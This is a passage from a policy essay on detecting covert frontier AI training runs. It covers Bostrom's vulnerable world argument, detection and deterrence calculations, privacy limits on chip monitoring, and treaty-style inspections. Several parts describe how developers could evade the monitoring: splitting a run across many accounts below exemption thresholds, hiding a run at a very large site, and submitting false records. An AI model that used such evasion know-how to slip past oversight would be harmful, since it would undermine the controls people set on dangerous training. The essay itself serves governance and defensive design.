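Even if every inspection worked, a sentinel network would miss some runs. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom explains why that might be unacceptable. He compares inventing to drawing balls from an urn. So far, humanity has not drawn a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to need uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make usable. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a nuclear weapon from glass, metal and a battery.

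Among billions of people, a few would want to use such a weapon, whatever the punishment. If *N* people could do it, each tries with probability *p* in a year and surveillance stops a share *c* of the attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is about

1 − e^(−*Np*(1 − *c*)).

Suppose a million people could cause a catastrophe and one in 100,000 of them tries each year. That makes ten attempts a year. If surveillance stops 99% of them, there is still about a 10% chance of catastrophe each year, and a 63% chance over a decade. A sentinel network that stopped 76% would almost certainly fail within two years. Its operators would also have no chance to learn from the failure, as a health agency can after a missed outbreak.

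Bostrom therefore considers a world in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and software alerts officials to anything suspicious. He argues that partial coverage would not be enough if one undetected person could cause a catastrophe. He doesn't claim that a black ball exists, and he acknowledges that surveillance on this scale could entrench a tyranny.

### How well the replies hold up

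Frontier training is far from this scenario because it needs rare equipment. Almost no one can obtain 30,000 chips and 50 MW of power, so governments can watch chip factories and large data centres closely without monitoring individuals. Part of Bostrom's argument still applies, because governments would need to monitor nearly all large clusters.

It also assumes that a missed run is less final than a nuclear explosion. If 50 organisations could carry out a covert run and each had a 1% chance per year of trying, a network that detected 76% of runs would miss one about every eight years. That may be tolerable if there is time to find the model before it does serious harm, but not if the model could cause a catastrophe as soon as it was finished.

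Another objection is that mass surveillance is dangerous in itself. Scher warns that even monitoring aimed at AI research could be misused for political repression or to suppress legitimate work. Government surveillance would be least useful when the covert project was the government's own. Mass collection can also achieve very little. In 2014 a US oversight board found no terrorism investigation in which bulk collection of Americans' phone records had changed the outcome.

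Partial coverage can also deter covert runs. Suppose a covert run costs $138 million and produces a model worth $500 million, which the developer loses if caught. With a 50% chance of discovery, a fine of $224 million is enough to make the run unprofitable. With a 10% chance, the fine must be about $3.1 billion. But no fine deters a developer who expects the model to put the developer beyond the reach of the law, or who wants to cause a catastrophe.

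All these replies weaken as the compute needed for a dangerous system falls. If the trends described earlier continue, a run that needs a site of 53 to 62 MW today would need only about 0.1 MW in four years, and the computers would fit in one shipping container. Far more people could then afford the run, and deterrence would have to work on all of them.

Restrictions on AI research and a chip registry are both far less intrusive than watching everyone, so governments should try them first. If a single server could eventually train a catastrophic system, neither would be enough, and Bostrom's argument would be much harder to answer. (Defenders with far more compute might by then have good protection against such a system, but nobody can count on that.)

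### Limiting what the network collects

A network that monitors chips can still collect too much. Cloud customers object that monitoring could expose their trade secrets or their own clients' data, and some would move to a provider that didn't take part. The simplest safeguard is to use readings that reveal no model contents, such as power draw and chip-hours.

A network loses little sensitivity by not reading customers' code and data. In the earlier scenario tree for a cloud tenant, a perfect classifier raised the chance of detection only from 52% to 56%. If reading code and data made the classifier perfect but cut participation by providers from 70% to below about 64%, the network would detect fewer runs. Power readings can't show what a model is for, so investigators would still need to see some records after an alarm.

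Thresholds can exempt ordinary users altogether. The next table shows what a customer just below each threshold could do:

| Exempt customers with fewer than | Time for one of them to reach 10²⁶ FLOP | Accounts needed to finish in 96 days |
|---|---|---|
| 100 H100s | 79 years | About 300 |
| 1,000 H100s | 8 years | About 30 |
| 10,000 H100s | 290 days | About 3 |

A threshold of 1,000 H100s would exempt students, most academics and most small companies, and no single exempt customer could reach the limit within 740 days. The network would become less sensitive only to developers who split a run among dozens of accounts, and providers could partly make up for this by checking who owns each account. The threshold would have to fall over time, because after two years of threefold annual gains in training efficiency, a customer with 1,000 H100s could produce an equally good model in about 11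 months.

Providers could also keep the detailed readings and release them only after an alarm. The central body would then have no store of sensitive data for hackers to steal, but it couldn't recognise a run divided among five providers. Providers could restore most of that ability by sending it each large customer's monthly chip-hours, using the same code for a customer at every provider. They could also send a digital fingerprint of each day's records, which would reveal later changes but not entries that were false from the start.

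### Limiting how long it keeps data and who can use it

Deletion dates have to allow for long runs. If providers deleted everything after 90 days, the remaining records would cover nearly all of a 96-day run but only an eighth of a 740-day one. Under a better rule, providers would delete detailed power readings after 30 days unless there had been an alarm, and keep monthly chip-hours for three years. Deleting old readings would make an alarm harder to check but no less likely, because a cumulative test like CUSUM needs only its running score. A staff member who came forward after four years would have no records to support their account.

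Civil-liberties groups worry that governments will find other uses for the data, as happened in Singapore. The government there assured people that data from its COVID-19 contact-tracing system, TraceTogether, would be used only for contact tracing. In January 2021 it admitted that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations and had already done so in a murder case. After public anger, parliament limited police use to seven kinds of serious crime.

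An AI law should therefore forbid any other use of the data from the start, make violations a crime and stop courts from accepting the data as evidence in other cases. This would not make covert runs harder to detect, and may make them easier to detect because companies would be more willing to take part. But investigators who stumbled on evidence of fraud could not pass it on. A government would find that hard to defend in a notorious case, so the ban might not last.

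A judge could check that there are good grounds for an audit before auditors open a company's records. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, might approve warrants. A two-day limit on this review would delay the finding in the earlier timeline from day 26 to day 28, while an open-ended hearing could give the training run time to finish. If the judge missed the deadline, auditors could begin anyway and destroy what they had collected if the judge later ruled against the audit.

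Each year, the central body should publish how many alarms it received, how many it cleared at each step and how long that took. These totals would partly make up for the secrecy of individual investigations. PAHO already publishes the number of requests it sent to each country and the number of replies. Evaders could learn how the classifier works from the details of each false alarm, so the body should give those details only to an independent auditor.

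### Inspections without espionage

States fear, with some reason, that inspectors will be spies. In 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Iraqi communications. Companies have a similar fear about their competitors.

The chemical treaty deals with this through "managed access". The inspection team can't include nationals of the accusing state or the inspected state. It has to start with the least intrusive methods it considers acceptable, and it can't keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. The inspected state can remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off computers, but it must make every reasonable effort to show that whatever it hides is innocent. According to Tucker, British officials who ran trial inspections concluded that no building was too sensitive for some form of access.

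Logging off the computers would defeat an AI inspection, because they hold most of the evidence. The treaty also lets a state ask inspectors to choose a sample of buildings or rooms at random, and random sampling would work better for AI. If a covert run occupies 30,000 of a site's 100,000 chips and inspectors check ten randomly chosen servers, they have a 97% chance of picking at least one used in the run. If the same run were hidden at a site with a million chips, they would need to check about 100 servers for a 95% chance. The operator would have to leave every job in place until the inspectors had finished, and a sealed power meter could help to confirm this.

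Inspectors may not need to read what is on those servers. Scher favours automated code review, which could report evidence of a violation and nothing else. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where such checks could run without revealing either side's secrets. For inspections without such a centre, Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors enough access to rule out an unauthorised run but not enough to see exactly what the chips are doing. A state that used the same chips for military work might refuse even that, and the central body would then have to decide how suspicious the refusal was.
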